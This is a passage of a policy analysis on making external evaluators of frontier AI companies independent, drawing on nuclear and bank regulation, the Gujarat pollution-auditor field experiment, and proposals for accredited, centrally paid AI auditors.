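| Power to stop work | None personally, but the NRC can order a shutdown | None personally, but the regulator can issue orders | None |
| Who can remove them | NRC, not the licensee | The regulator, not the bank | METR can reassign them, and Anthropic can end their access |

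Anthropic funds the work of Accenture's evaluators, so their entry in the table's row on pay would differ from METR's. The table omits pressure from the evaluator's own employer. Segarra's dispute was with her employer, the New York Fed, which was legally independent of Goldman. METR's managers could likewise overrule an evaluator to preserve the relationship with Anthropic. A formal procedure for recording such disagreements, like the NRC's, would help.

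### The Gujarat experiment

The bank cases can't show how much it matters who chooses and pays the checker. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution in India, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

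The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator changed several rules together:

- it assigned auditors to plants at random
- it paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements
- technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor to measure the pollution again
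- in the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from their chimneys. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. An improbable number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had made up passing figures.

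Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest people. These plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical variation between plants, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

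The regulator assigned plants to the two groups at random, so the new rules almost certainly caused these improvements. This makes the evidence much stronger than that from the bank studies. But the trial can't show which rule contributed most, because the plants in the reformed group were subject to all of them. Central payment without repeat measurements, for example, might have had much less effect.

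The results would also not transfer automatically to AI. A second team can measure the dust from a chimney a few weeks later and get a comparable answer, but two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one ran the model with better supporting software. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make the results of outside evaluations hard to compare and that repeating a test may require a copy of the model itself, EconoTimes reported. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave managers reason to care about an honest report, while METR's readers have no such power over AI companies.

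### Proposals for external auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a system that addresses several of these weaknesses. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would accredit audit firms and could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American companies' auditors.

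The proposal grades audits by how far a reader can trust them. Level 1 is current best practice and would be the minimum for frontier developers. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible; at level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Permanent access like METR's should help an auditor reach level 2. Redaction reduces what the public can learn from an audit but does not lower the audit's level.

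The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, and some of his co-authors work at the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their organisations would gain importance if governments required audits. A legislator should therefore consult them about the access auditors need, but seek other advice on how many audits to require.

Re-checking evaluators' reports and paying evaluators centrally can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $10 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. An honest but harsh report then costs the evaluator $2 million on average. Also suppose an accreditation body re-checks one report in five and withdraws accreditation, worth $20 million, from any evaluator it catches softening a report.

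| Chance that a re-check exposes a softened report | Expected penalty for softening | Expected cost of honesty | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4m | $2m | Honesty |
| 50% | $2m | $2m | Neither |
| 25% | $1m | $2m | Softening |
| 25%, with central payment and assignment | $1m | $0 | Honesty |

In Gujarat, a second measurement could expose a false one, so re-checks alone had a good chance of working. With AI, two competent teams can honestly disagree, so a lenient evaluator is more likely to escape detection. That makes it more important that the company neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. Evaluators who are paid centrally may still be lenient because they hope for a job at the company or want to keep a friend there.

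Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. If the Accord's six signatories each contributed $50 million, the pool would have $300 million a year. An independent body could assign accredited evaluators to companies by lot for perhaps three years, excluding any with a conflict of interest. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the draw might sometimes have only one or two candidates. Each rotation would also lose some knowledge of the company, as it does at nuclear plants.

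A company unhappy with its evaluator could still leave a voluntary pool and withdraw its $50 million. A law imposing compulsory fees, like the NRC's, would prevent this and could also give evaluators a right of access that the company can't revoke.
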